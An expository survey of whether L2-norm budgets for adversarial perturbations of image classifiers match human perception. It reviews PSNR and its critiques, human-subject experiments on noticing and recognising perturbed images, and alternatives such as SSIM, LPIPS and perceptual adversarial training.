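Engineers were measuring damage to images by squared differences long before anyone attacked a neural network. The *mean squared error* (MSE) between two images x and y with d values is

MSE = [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²] / d.

For a perturbation that uses the whole L2 budget, this is ε²/d, the square of the RMS change. Engineers often convert it to the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

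PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the largest value a pixel can have. With values from 0 to 1, M is 1 and the formula becomes 20 log₁₀(√d / ε). A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and halving the L2 norm adds about 6 dB. The table converts the customary budgets.

| Images | L2 budget | MSE on the 0–255 scale (arithmetic) | PSNR (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 332 | 23 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 41 dB |
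| ImageNet | 3 | 3.9 | 42 dB |

As a rough guide, *PSNR explained*, a page from the software company Fora Soft, gives 30 to 50 dB as typical for video with 256 levels per value. By that standard, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets allow errors about as large as those in ordinary compressed video, while the MNIST budget allows much larger ones.

An attack at 41 dB may be more visible than compression at 41 dB, so the smaller budgets may be less harmless than this comparison makes them look. Compression software can put its errors where people are unlikely to see them. Wang and Bovik mention that simple models of perception went into the JPEG quantisation table, which determines how coarsely the format stores patterns of each fineness. An attacker instead chooses a perturbation for its effect on the classifier.

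Wang and Bovik's main criticism of mean squared error (MSE) is that images with equal error can differ greatly in quality. They altered a photograph of Einstein in six ways, each with an MSE between 306 and 313: a contrast stretch, a uniform change in brightness, Gaussian noise, scattered extreme pixels, heavy JPEG compression and blur. The brightened picture still looks good, but the compressed and blurred ones are clearly damaged. Wang and Bovik describe all six as lying near the surface of one "equal-MSE hypersphere" around the original, which is an L2 sphere.

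They trace the problem to four assumptions that anyone who judges images by squared error, or by any other Lp norm, implicitly accepts:

- The arrangement of the pixels doesn't matter. Wang and Bovik sorted the pixels of a photograph by brightness and rearranged a noisy copy in the same way. The squared error stayed the same, but the noise became much more obvious.
- The relation between the error and the picture doesn't matter. They added one error pattern to two photographs, and it did far more visible damage to the one it didn't resemble.
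- The sign of each error doesn't matter. Raising every pixel by 20 grey levels only brightens a picture, but raising some and lowering others at random covers it in noise. Both give an MSE of 400.
- All pixels are equally important. The noise that stood out on a smooth face and vanished in texture is their counterexample.

They also had a computer search the sphere for the best and worst pictures at a fixed squared error, according to SSIM, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The results differed strikingly in quality. Wang helped develop SSIM, and both authors favour it here, but readers can see the differences in the printed pictures without any score.

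These examples don't settle whether people can see the perturbations in a small L2 ball. The Einstein pictures have a PSNR of about 23 dB, close to the MNIST budget, and their RMS change of nearly 18 grey levels is eight or nine times what the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets allow. They also concern image quality, and a person may notice a change without thinking the picture looks worse. Still, arrangement, sign and texture, which explain the differences between the examples, can also affect the visibility of much smaller changes.

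Some researchers defend squared error for limited uses. Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari (2008), in *Scope of validity of PSNR in image/video quality assessment*, found that PSNR, which is computed from squared error, is a valid measure of video quality as long as the content and the type of compression stay the same. When the content changes, its correlation with people's ratings drops sharply. Korhonen and You, in *Peak signal-to-noise ratio revisited*, attribute much of PSNR's poor reputation to differences in content, which systematically raise or lower the PSNR values of some pictures. They report that with fixed content and one type of distortion, PSNR can do about as well as more complex measures and sometimes better.

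This defence supports some uses of the L2 norm in attacks better than others. If one attack finds two perturbations for the same photograph, the one with the smaller norm is probably less visible, particularly if the two have a similar pattern. This gives some support to searching for the smallest perturbation. But a fixed budget for a whole dataset sets the same limit for a photograph of a clear sky as for one of a gravel path, and PSNR does badly at comparisons between such different images. When a fine-grained perturbation made for a standard network is compared with a smoother one made for a robust network, the type of distortion differs as well.

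By 2020, video engineers were adjusting PSNR. *A study of the extended perceptually weighted peak signal-to-noise ratio (XPSNR)* says that alternatives, including its own weighted version, were developed because plain PSNR is relatively poor at estimating visual quality.

### How the assumption entered the field

Research on adversarial examples adopted squared distance with little of this debate. The first papers judged invisibility from printed pictures. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues wrote that two images with a small L2 or L∞ distortion "will appear visually identical", without giving evidence or a citation.

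The sentence covers changes of very different sizes. Their L2 distance of 0.005, read as an RMS change, corresponds to a PSNR of 46 dB. Their usual L∞ limit of 0.031 allows an RMS change six times as large, or about 30 dB, if every value changes by the full amount, so the claim may hold for only one of the two. Their results did not depend on the claim, because they set out to break published defences within the limits claimed for each defence, and an attack within those limits counted whether or not anyone could see it. This may help explain why the claim was accepted without support.

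Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers to see how other researchers justified using pixel norms in attacks. Of these papers, 27 used pixel norms, and each of the 27 had more than 100 citations. Among those 27, 20 per cent assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, 50 per cent used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The figures cover all Lp norms, so they don't show how many authors had L2 in mind, and they describe the literature only up to 2019.

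In signal processing, too, Wang and Bovik attribute the popularity of squared error partly to convention, since researchers need to compare new results with old ones. They sum up one common attitude as "everyone else uses it." According to them, even Gauss, who introduced the measure, noted that it was an arbitrary but convenient stand-in for the actual loss in an application. They ask engineers to use other measures alongside squared error where perception matters, not to give it up.

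Sen and colleagues also turned the assumption into a precise hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is one norm, with a threshold r for each image, such that a typical observer notices a perturbation exactly when its length in that norm is r or more. Length alone would then predict whether people see a change, whatever its pattern or position.

This hypothesis is weaker than the assumption many papers make when they use L2 budgets, because it allows a different threshold for every image. To call every change within a budget of 0.5 imperceptible, a researcher would have to show that 0.5 is below the threshold of every image in the dataset, including those with plain areas where no texture hides the change. Sen and colleagues tested only the weaker hypothesis on human observers, and their results contradicted it for every norm.

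## What do experiments with people show?

Researchers test whether people notice a change separately from whether they can still recognise the content. To test noticing, they usually show the original and altered pictures and ask whether the two differ, while to test recognition they show the altered picture alone and ask what is in it.

The claim that L2 attacks are invisible means that people don't notice the changes to the image. The public rankings rely on the weaker condition that the true label should stay the same, which concerns whether people can still recognize what the image shows.

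### Raising a change until people see it

Sen and colleagues measured the *just-noticeable difference* (JND), the smallest change at which an observer reports that a picture looks different. They enrolled 68 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker started from a 299 × 299 pixel ImageNet photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step and another key to weaken it, then submitted the picture when they thought it had just become different from the original.

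There were 30 of these trials, one for each combination of three photographs and ten kinds of change. In four more trials, which tested attention, the picture stayed the same until the twentieth step and then suddenly became very noisy. The results include only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that jump in all four trials.

Eight of the ten kinds of change moved every value in a chosen set by the same amount. The sets ranged from the red value of a single pixel to all 268,203 values in the picture. Values in the darker half of the scale rose and the others fell, so none left the allowed range. The other two kinds followed adversarial perturbations against Inception v3, one from the fast sign-based attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and the other from PGD.

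The table lists the median thresholds that the paper gives as numbers. The L2 norms are calculated on the 0-to-1 scale. In the first row, for example, changing 288 values by 31 grey levels each gives a norm of 31 × √288 = 526, which is 2.1 after dividing by 255.

| Picture | What changed | Values changed | Grey levels per value | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 2.1 |
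| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| Panda | Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Panda | Sign-based attack | Up to 268,203 | 4.0 (average) | At least 8.1 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Cat | Central block, 8 × 12 pixels | 288 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cat | 288 pixels around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 | 2.5 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 | 4.1 |
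| Cat | Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 | 8.2 |
| Macaw | PGD attack | Up to 268,203 | 2.0 (RMS) | 4.1 |
| Macaw | Whole picture | 268,203 | 8.5 | 17.3 |

The L2 norm alone does not determine whether people see a change. If it did, all the rows for the same picture would have about the same norm, but the panda's range from 2.1 to 19.3. On the macaw, people noticed the PGD change at a norm of 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, but noticed an equal change to every value only at 4,402. A statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 3 in 10¹⁶.

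Both macaw changes cover the whole picture, so spread can't explain the gap, but the pattern probably does. The equal change moves both dark and light values towards mid-grey, which mostly lowers the photograph's contrast. PGD mixes small increases and decreases in pixel values, which look something like grain.

The result for the panda image was even stranger. People needed 6 grey levels to notice a change in the central square, but 9.5 to notice one across the whole picture. The second perturbation contains the first and adds to it, so it is larger in every norm, yet it was harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white panda made the edge of the square stand out.

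Visibility also depended on the position and colour of the changes. In the cat image, people noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 grey levels, but changes to 288 scattered red values only at 62. In the panda image, people were almost twice as sensitive when all three colours of a pixel changed together as when the same number of red values changed alone.

### What the thresholds imply for the usual budgets

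The customary ImageNet budget of 3 applies to pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. At 299 × 299, the same RMS change per value gives a norm of 4.0. The median participant noticed the PGD perturbation on the macaw at 4.1, almost exactly this rescaled budget. That is only one photograph and one perturbation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the budget keeps attacks well below what people notice. The more concentrated changes, which were the scattered pixels on the panda, the small block on the cat and the red pixels around the cat's eyes, all became noticeable below a norm of 3, the budget before adjusting for the larger picture.

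Luo and colleagues looked through examples and roughly estimated that sign-based changes become visible at about 15 grey levels. For the panda image, the figure for the same kind of attack is 4.0. People using the arrow-key method evidently notice changes that they would miss in a casual inspection.

An attack that searches for the shortest perturbation may well leave no visible change on a photograph where an attack that uses up a budget of 3 would. Against an undefended Inception v3, also at 299 × 299, Carlini and Wagner needed an average norm of only 0.32 to reach the easiest wrong label. That is about a thirteenth of the macaw threshold and less than a sixth of the lowest threshold in the table.

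Many participants also failed to notice a large change to a single red value. They gave up after raising it by 128 grey levels, which is a norm of 0.5. This doesn't mean that changes within the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 are invisible, because a pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to the same width on the screen would cover 87 times the area of a pixel in the experiment.

### Looking for a better exponent

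Sen and colleagues compared L2, which fits very badly, with norms that use other exponents p. They divided each threshold by the norm of the photograph itself and looked for the norm that gave the least variable results. L3 did best, but its thresholds still varied considerably from one kind of change to another.

The reason is visible in the table. Suppose one perturbation changes s₁ values by a₁ each and another changes s₂ values by a₂ each. They have the same p-norm when

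a₁ s₁^(1/p) = a₂ s₂^(1/p).

If both changes are at the threshold where people notice them, this equation gives the p that would make the two thresholds equal. For the panda's 96 scattered pixels and its central square, p is 2.8. For the small block and the large square on the cat it is 4.4, and for the panda's scattered pixels and the whole picture it is 5.8. The equation has no solution for the panda's square and the whole picture, or for two changes that affect the same number of values but have different thresholds, like the red pixels on the cat. L3 is a compromise, because no single exponent fits all the pairs.

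All three available exponents are above 2, so concentrated changes were more visible than widespread ones of equal L2 length. To that extent, the data support the argument that spreading a change helps to hide it. But the exponents come from regular changes, mostly in one direction within any small area. The grainy PGD perturbation covered the whole macaw, yet its threshold, 4.1, was about the same as that of 288 scattered red values on the cat.

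### How far to trust these thresholds

The method is sensitive because participants knew that something would change, had no time limit, and could switch back and forth between versions in the same place on the screen. People notice a small, sudden change in a picture more easily than a difference between two pictures seen separately. Sen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that an inspector who receives a single image has none of these advantages.

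The experiment is also a little imprecise. The researchers accepted attention trials that were off by two steps, which they attributed to keys repeating automatically. In the two adversarial directions, each step added an L2 norm of 0.5 before rounding, so an error of two steps would be about a quarter of the macaw's PGD threshold. The three photographs, all of animals and all popular in research on attacks, are also a small sample of ImageNet.

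The thresholds are L2 lengths of perturbations that probably came from L∞ searches. The sign-based attack limits L∞ by design. The paper doesn't name the norm for PGD, but it says that all attack settings followed the papers that introduced the methods, which suggests L∞ again. The experimenters then scaled the resulting pattern up or down and measured its L2 length. A true L2 attack would put more of its change on the most influential values, which are often on the object, and the example of the cat's eyes suggests that people look there.

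### Two pictures, one second each

People noticed the changes less often in a study that used actual L2 attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed Mechanical Turk workers an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version of it, in random order. Each picture appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. The workers then said whether the two were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each.

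Some pairs contained the same picture twice, and people called 4.1 per cent of these "different". One calculated column in the table corrects for such false alarms in the standard way, by subtracting 4.1 from the observed percentage and dividing the result by 0.959. The other calculated column assumes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

| L2 budget (0–1 scale) | Grey levels per value (RMS) | Judged "different" | Corrected for false alarms | Attack success |
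|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.5 | 8% | 4% | 41% |
| 4.7 | 3.1 | 12% | 8% | 59% |
| 9.4 | 6.2 | 51% | 49% | 89% |

The usual budget of 3 lies between the first two rows, so these observers would see a difference in perhaps one pair in ten, not much above the rate for identical pictures. At triple that budget, they would see the change about half the time. Visibility rises steeply between 4.7 and 9.4, so a researcher who picks a somewhat larger budget can't assume that the change will stay hidden.

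In the macaw experiment, however, half the participants had noticed a PGD change by the time it reached 2.0 grey levels per value. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the blank screen removes the flicker that appears when one version directly replaces another, and one second is a short time to search a photograph. The averages in Laidlaw and colleagues also cover many photographs, while the macaw experiment used only one. Whether a change with an L2 norm of 3 is visible therefore depends on how people view the images.

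Each attack in the study targeted a classifier that had already been trained against attacks of that type. Perturbations made against such classifiers tend to have coarser, more object-like patterns, which should make them easier to see. Perturbations of the same length against an ordinary network would probably be even less visible.

### Which attack gets the most for its visibility?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested L2 and four other narrow threat models: limited L∞ changes, limited changes to the frequency components that JPEG files store, a spatial attack that shifts parts of the picture slightly, and a recolouring attack that shifts its colours. They compared how often each attack succeeded against the classifier hardened against it with how often people noticed the change.

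Among these five, L2 attacks were the most successful relative to how visible they were. With the largest budgets, people judged 51 per cent of both the L2 pairs and the JPEG pairs to be different, but the L2 attack succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time and the JPEG attack 44 per cent. With medium budgets, the L2 attack succeeded 59 per cent of the time and people noticed 12 per cent of its changes, compared with 44 per cent and 11 per cent for the L∞ attack. The recolouring attack did worst with medium budgets, succeeding only 31 per cent of the time even though people noticed 42 per cent of its changes.

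This is the best experimental argument for L2 as a model of an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but the success rates depend on how well training protects a classifier against each attack as well as on the attack itself. If adversarial training works less well against L2 attacks, they will look strong in this comparison even if they are no harder to see. Two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues built around a learned perceptual distance also did better than L2.

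The same data show again that L2 length is a poor guide to visibility when the type of perturbation changes. An L∞ attack with a limit of 8 grey levels can reach an L2 norm of 12.2 on a 224 × 224 photograph. People judged 39 per cent of the L∞ pairs to be different, compared with 51 per cent of the pairs for L2 attacks limited to a norm of 9.4. If the L∞ perturbations came close to their maximum norm, as they usually do, they were longer than the L2 perturbations but less visible. Each percentage is based on several hundred judgements, so the gap of 12 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

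Laidlaw and colleagues describe L2 and L∞ threat models as "near subsets" of the set of all imperceptible changes. Their own results support this for the two smaller L2 budgets but contradict it for the largest. The people in their study saw only ImageNet photographs, so the results don't show whether people notice changes to small images, such as those in CIFAR-10. The paper tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at an L2 budget of 1, twice the usual one.

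### Judging a picture without the original

In practice, people checking images often have nothing to compare them with. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested this situation with 346 participants, but they used six *unrestricted* attacks, which do not limit the norm of the pixel changes, instead of L2 attacks. Three recolour a photograph, and the other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to redraw some or all of it.

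Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and a short exercise in spotting edited pictures. Each then rated 50 untouched ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". The selection was random, so a participant might never see the original of an attacked picture.

People could tell attacked photographs from untouched ones for all six attacks. Across the six experiments, average ratings ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 for untouched photographs and from −1.69 to −0.52 for attacked ones. The least noticeable attack, AdvPP, had a gap of 1.1 points between the two averages and fooled the classifier in only 8 per cent of attempts. The attack with the widest gap, 2.7 points, succeeded in 92 per cent.

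These attacks faced a classifier hardened against L∞ changes of 4 grey levels, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that this may have forced some of them into more obvious alterations. The results therefore don't carry over to an L2 attack of modest size. The ratings for untouched photographs suggest that faint noise might go unnoticed. People who had just practised spotting edits gave real pictures an average rating of at most about 1 out of 2, so they were unsure about those too. Fazlija and colleagues also note that many ImageNet pictures are old, low in resolution and full of artefacts, so a little extra grain could easily look like another artefact.

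The paper's standard of proof is more useful for the L2 question. To show that people can't tell real and altered pictures apart, Fazlija and colleagues require evidence that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2 points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the sample may have been too small to detect one. They use two tests, one to rule out that real pictures score more than 0.2 points higher and one to rule out that altered pictures do. All six attacks failed the first test.

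No L2 attack has passed such a test in the experiments described here. The paper nevertheless treats norm limits as one way to ensure that adversarial noise stays imperceptible, and raises concerns only about attacks without them. The results at a budget of 9.4 show that a norm limit ensures this only if it is small enough.

### Do people still recognise the picture?

Sharif and colleagues asked people what they saw instead of whether anything had changed. In their L2 study, 99 participants chose which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes each small picture showed. Each participant saw 25 pictures, at the original size and at two and four times that size. One group saw unaltered pictures, and two groups saw adversarial examples at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals.

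The two altered sets differed in the attack's starting picture. A search using the similarity measure SSIM selected pictures at distance 6 from the original, with high similarity to it for one set and low similarity for the other. The attack then followed the classifier's gradient and rescaled the perturbation to length 6 after every step.

| Pictures | Participants | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
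|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25 | 93% | 4.31 |
| L2 distance 6, high-similarity start | 38 | 89% | 4.37 |
| L2 distance 6, low-similarity start | 36 | 57% | 2.97 |

At the same L2 distance, one set of pictures was almost as easy to name as the originals and the other caused errors 43 per cent of the time. L2 distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether people recognise a picture.

A distance of 6 is twelve times the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and the low-similarity set was built to be confusing, so these results don't show that ordinary L2 attacks make pictures unrecognisable. Sharif and colleagues say that their findings don't show earlier adversarial examples to be perceptible, and that with lower thresholds it may be impossible to fool people at all. It seems very unlikely that a change of 0.5 would often make a recognisable frog look like something else.

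The result for the high-similarity set also calls for some caution. The paper calls 6 a reasonable bound because 89 per cent was not significantly lower than 93 per cent. The groups had 25 and 38 people, and Fazlija and colleagues warn against drawing this kind of conclusion from the lack of a significant difference. Participants also only had to name the object, so they could have seen heavy noise and still answered correctly. The study therefore doesn't show how large a perturbation must be before people notice it, and the paper describes its measure as only a stand-in for similarity.

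A parallel study used an L∞ limit of 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels. People correctly named 91 per cent of the unaltered pictures, 79 per cent of those altered when the attack was designed to preserve similarity, and 36 per cent when it was designed to reduce similarity. The largest possible L2 norm under this limit is 5.5, so these perturbations had L2 norms below 6 yet harmed recognition more. The comparison is loose because the pictures and attack procedures differed, but the result is consistent with the visibility data.

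### Changes that steer what people see

A perturbation's effect on people depends heavily on the classifier used to design it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, tested perturbations of ImageNet photographs with L2 budgets of up to about 30. At these sizes, perturbations designed with ordinary networks hardly affected the categories people reported, but perturbations of the same L2 norm designed with adversarially trained networks often changed them, and could push people towards a category the experimenters had picked in advance.

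A norm of 30 is ten times the usual ImageNet budget and works out to 19.7 grey levels per value at 224 × 224 pixels, so this result, too, is evidence about large L2 balls. It is consistent with the object-like patterns in perturbations against hardened networks.

Much smaller changes can influence people slightly but measurably. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered within L∞ limits from 2 to 16 grey levels, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Even at the lowest limit, people picked the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance.

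Because no value changed by more than 2 grey levels, the RMS change can't exceed 2 either, which is what the customary ImageNet L2 budget allows. This influence therefore exists inside an L2 ball of ordinary size. But the participants had to choose one of the two versions, and a slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking a vase for a cat. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures only briefly, did find such mistakes, though Sharif and colleagues point out that it allowed larger norms than attacks commonly use.

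### When the true label changes

If a change within the budget turns one object into another, a classifier that keeps the old label is wrong, even if it ranks as robust. This is easiest to show with handwritten digits, because a few strokes separate one class from the next. In the third study by Sharif and colleagues, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.5 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. People who saw the edited digits gave the original label only 3 per cent of the time, and they were nearly as confident as people who saw unaltered digits.

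An ordinary L0 attack that changed slightly more pixels, 4.9 per cent on average, left people's accuracy at 97 per cent. The number of changed pixels is evidently not enough to tell whether an edit changes the digit itself or only leaves specks on it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into an attack on robust classifiers. They altered MNIST digits until human labellers read a different digit, while classifiers designed to withstand changes of that size kept the original label. For some of those classifiers, a mathematical proof guaranteed that the label would not change, and therefore that it would be wrong. The limits on the changes included L∞ norms of 0.3 and 0.4, which allow L2 norms of up to 8.4 and 11.2.

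The customary L2 budget for MNIST is only 2, so neither study shows how often labels change inside that ball. Turning 35 pixels from black to white takes a norm of 5.9, nearly three times the budget. But an attacker with a norm of 2 can turn sixteen black pixels mid-grey, which might be enough to change the label of some untidy digits, such as a 4 whose top almost closes into a 9.

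## Which invisible changes does the L2 ball miss, and do other measures do better?

A large L2 ball contains images that people misread, as the CIFAR-10 experiments showed, but even a large ball leaves out many images that look much like the original. L2 distance compares each value only with the value at the same position, so shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance even though the picture looks the same.

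Sharif and colleagues give two examples from CIFAR-10, in which images of a dog and a horse are slightly rotated and shifted. A network labels the altered dog a cat and the altered horse a truck. Each altered image has an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original (the maximum possible is 55.43), more than thirty times the usual budget of 0.5. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ, and the largest difference is at least 0.87, so the usual L0 and L∞ limits exclude these images too.

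Enlarging the L2 ball to include these invisible changes would make it useless. A distance of 15.83 is an RMS change of 0.286 per value. If a picture's values have a standard deviation below 0.286, a ball of that radius around it also contains a blank image in the picture's average shade. This is probably true of most CIFAR-10 pictures.

### What happens when an edge moves

A row of eight values with an edge in the middle, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) when the edge shifts one pixel to the right. Only the fifth value changes, but it changes by 1, so the L2 distance is 1.

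In a 32 × 32 colour picture with such an edge running from top to bottom, the shift changes 96 values (32 rows × three colours) by 1 each. The distance is √96 ≈ 9.8, almost twenty times the budget. Software can also move an edge by a fraction of a pixel by blending neighbouring values. A shift of a twentieth of a pixel changes each of the 96 values by 0.05, for a distance of 0.49, nearly the whole budget.

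L2 distance is also a poor measure of how far something has moved. Moving the edge four pixels instead of one only doubles the distance. Moving a one-pixel-wide white line on a black background gives the same distance whether the line moves by one pixel or three. With alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift gives the largest possible distance, while a two-pixel shift changes nothing except at the borders.

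Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, allowed rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, shifts of up to 3.2 pixels and warps that move each pixel by up to 1.6 pixels. They describe small changes like these as nearly imperceptible, although 3.2 pixels is a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. Someone who flips between the original and the shifted copy will see the picture jump, but someone who sees only the copy has little reason to suspect a change.

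Warps change an image most along object boundaries, where a pixel can take a very different value from its neighbour, and least on flat backgrounds, which added noise can still change. Jordan and colleagues prove that for nearly all real images, combining a limited warp with limited L∞ noise produces pictures that neither could produce alone.

### Shifts in colour and brightness

Multiplying every value in an image x by c moves the image an L2 distance of |c − 1| · ‖x‖₂. A CIFAR-10 picture with an RMS value of 0.5 has a norm of 27.7, so brightening it by 5 per cent moves it by 1.4, nearly three times the usual budget of 0.5. The same brightening moves a 224 × 224 photograph with the same RMS value by 9.7, more than three times the customary budget of 3.

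Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, built a threat model around such changes. Their attacker must apply one function f to every pixel, so pixels that had the same colour still match. This preserves outlines and shading. The function may not move any colour too far, and it must move similar colours in similar ways. Their recolouring attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0 per cent. Combined with other attacks, it reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 3.6 per cent.

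They measured colour changes in red, green and blue (RGB) and in CIELUV, a colour scale on which equal distances are roughly equally noticeable. In their example, the RGB attack left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked more natural.

The evidence is mixed on whether uniform changes are harder to see. People tolerated a much larger L2 change to the macaw image when the change was uniform than when it was adversarial. But in the one-second comparisons, people noticed medium-strength recolourings far more often than medium-strength L2 attacks.

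### Structural similarity

SSIM compares small windows of two images, x and y, and averages the results. For each window, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)].

Here μx and μy are the average values, σx² and σy² are the variances, and σxy is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the constants are usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

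SSIM improves on L2 in some cases. It hardly penalises a uniform brightness shift, giving a score of 0.995 when a window's average rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and its pattern stays the same. It also allows for masking, where texture hides noise. Noise with an RMS size of 2 grey levels lowers the score to about 0.94 in a perfectly flat window, but only to 0.997 in a textured one with a standard deviation of 0.1, even though the L2 distance is the same in both.

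Small movements remain a problem for SSIM, because they put light and dark in different places and so reduce the covariance. Shifting the one-pixel stripes by one pixel gives a score close to −1, and Sharif and colleagues' shifted horse has an SSIM of 0.36. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), cropping two pixels and resizing the picture gave an SSIM of 0.696. Adversarial images with an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels had a higher average, 0.892.

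SSIM can also be high for images that show different things. Sharif and colleagues found scores of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another person's face. Adding uniform noise to the same two originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87.

Sharif and colleagues point out that combining measures doesn't automatically help. If an attacker must satisfy both an L2 limit and an SSIM limit, the shifted horse is still excluded. If satisfying either is enough, every misleading image that either limit allows is still allowed.

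### Learned perceptual distance

LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to two images. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Run both images through a network such as AlexNet and record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces at each position in the picture.
2. At each position, scale the layer's activations to an L2 length of 1.
3. Divide them by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
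4. Take the L2 distance between the two complete lists of scaled activations.

The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left out those weights because the distance works well without them.

An LPIPS ball is therefore an L2 ball in the space of activations. A small perturbation δ changes the activations by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. The ball is roughly the set of perturbations with ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ ε. In pixel space, this set is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions that affect the activations less. Its shape varies from image to image.

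Under an LPIPS bound, the strongest small step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g instead of the gradient g, where J is the Jacobian of the activations that LPIPS compares. Suppose two values in an image influence the classifier equally, but changing the first affects the activations twice as much. With a bound of 1, an L2 attacker changes both values by 0.71, while an LPIPS attacker changes the first by 0.22 and the second by 0.89.

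In the one-second comparisons, LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than L2. But the 0.94 correlation is based on averages for each of at most 21 attacks (seven types at three strengths), so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether someone will notice a change in a particular photograph.

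At very small distortions, simple handcrafted models of vision may work better than LPIPS. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) found that they captured masking and the effect of background brightness better. When a handcrafted model directed changes into textured areas, a perturbation with a peak of 14.5 grey levels was very hard to notice, while an L∞ limit of 4 grey levels left visible changes in flat areas such as sea and sky. The two perturbations weren't matched for L2 size. The textured one had an RMS change of about 1.6 grey levels (calculated from its PSNR of 43.8 dB), and the L∞ limit allows up to 4.

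LPIPS and SSIM can also give different results. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compared two versions of an attack at the same budget. Both had an SSIM of about 0.96, but their LPIPS distances were 0.24 and 0.38, and the version with the larger distance was more visible. In the same experiments, JPEG compression produced low LPIPS distances despite significant visible artefacts.

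### Training against a perceptual ball

Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS for *perceptual adversarial training* (PAT), which works like ordinary adversarial training except that the attacker searches an LPIPS ball. The distance can be computed with a separate AlexNet or with the network being trained, in which case the shape of the ball changes during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the classifiers against L∞, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks. On ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of the ImageNet classes, they also tested attacks on JPEG's frequency components. PAT used none of these attacks in training. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly. The "all of these" column counts a picture only if the classifier withstands every one of these attacks. LPA is Laidlaw and colleagues' LPIPS attack.

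| Images | Training | Unaltered | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All of these | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 85.0 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, own network | 82.4 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 75.3 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, own network | 72.6 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
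| ImageNet-100 | PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

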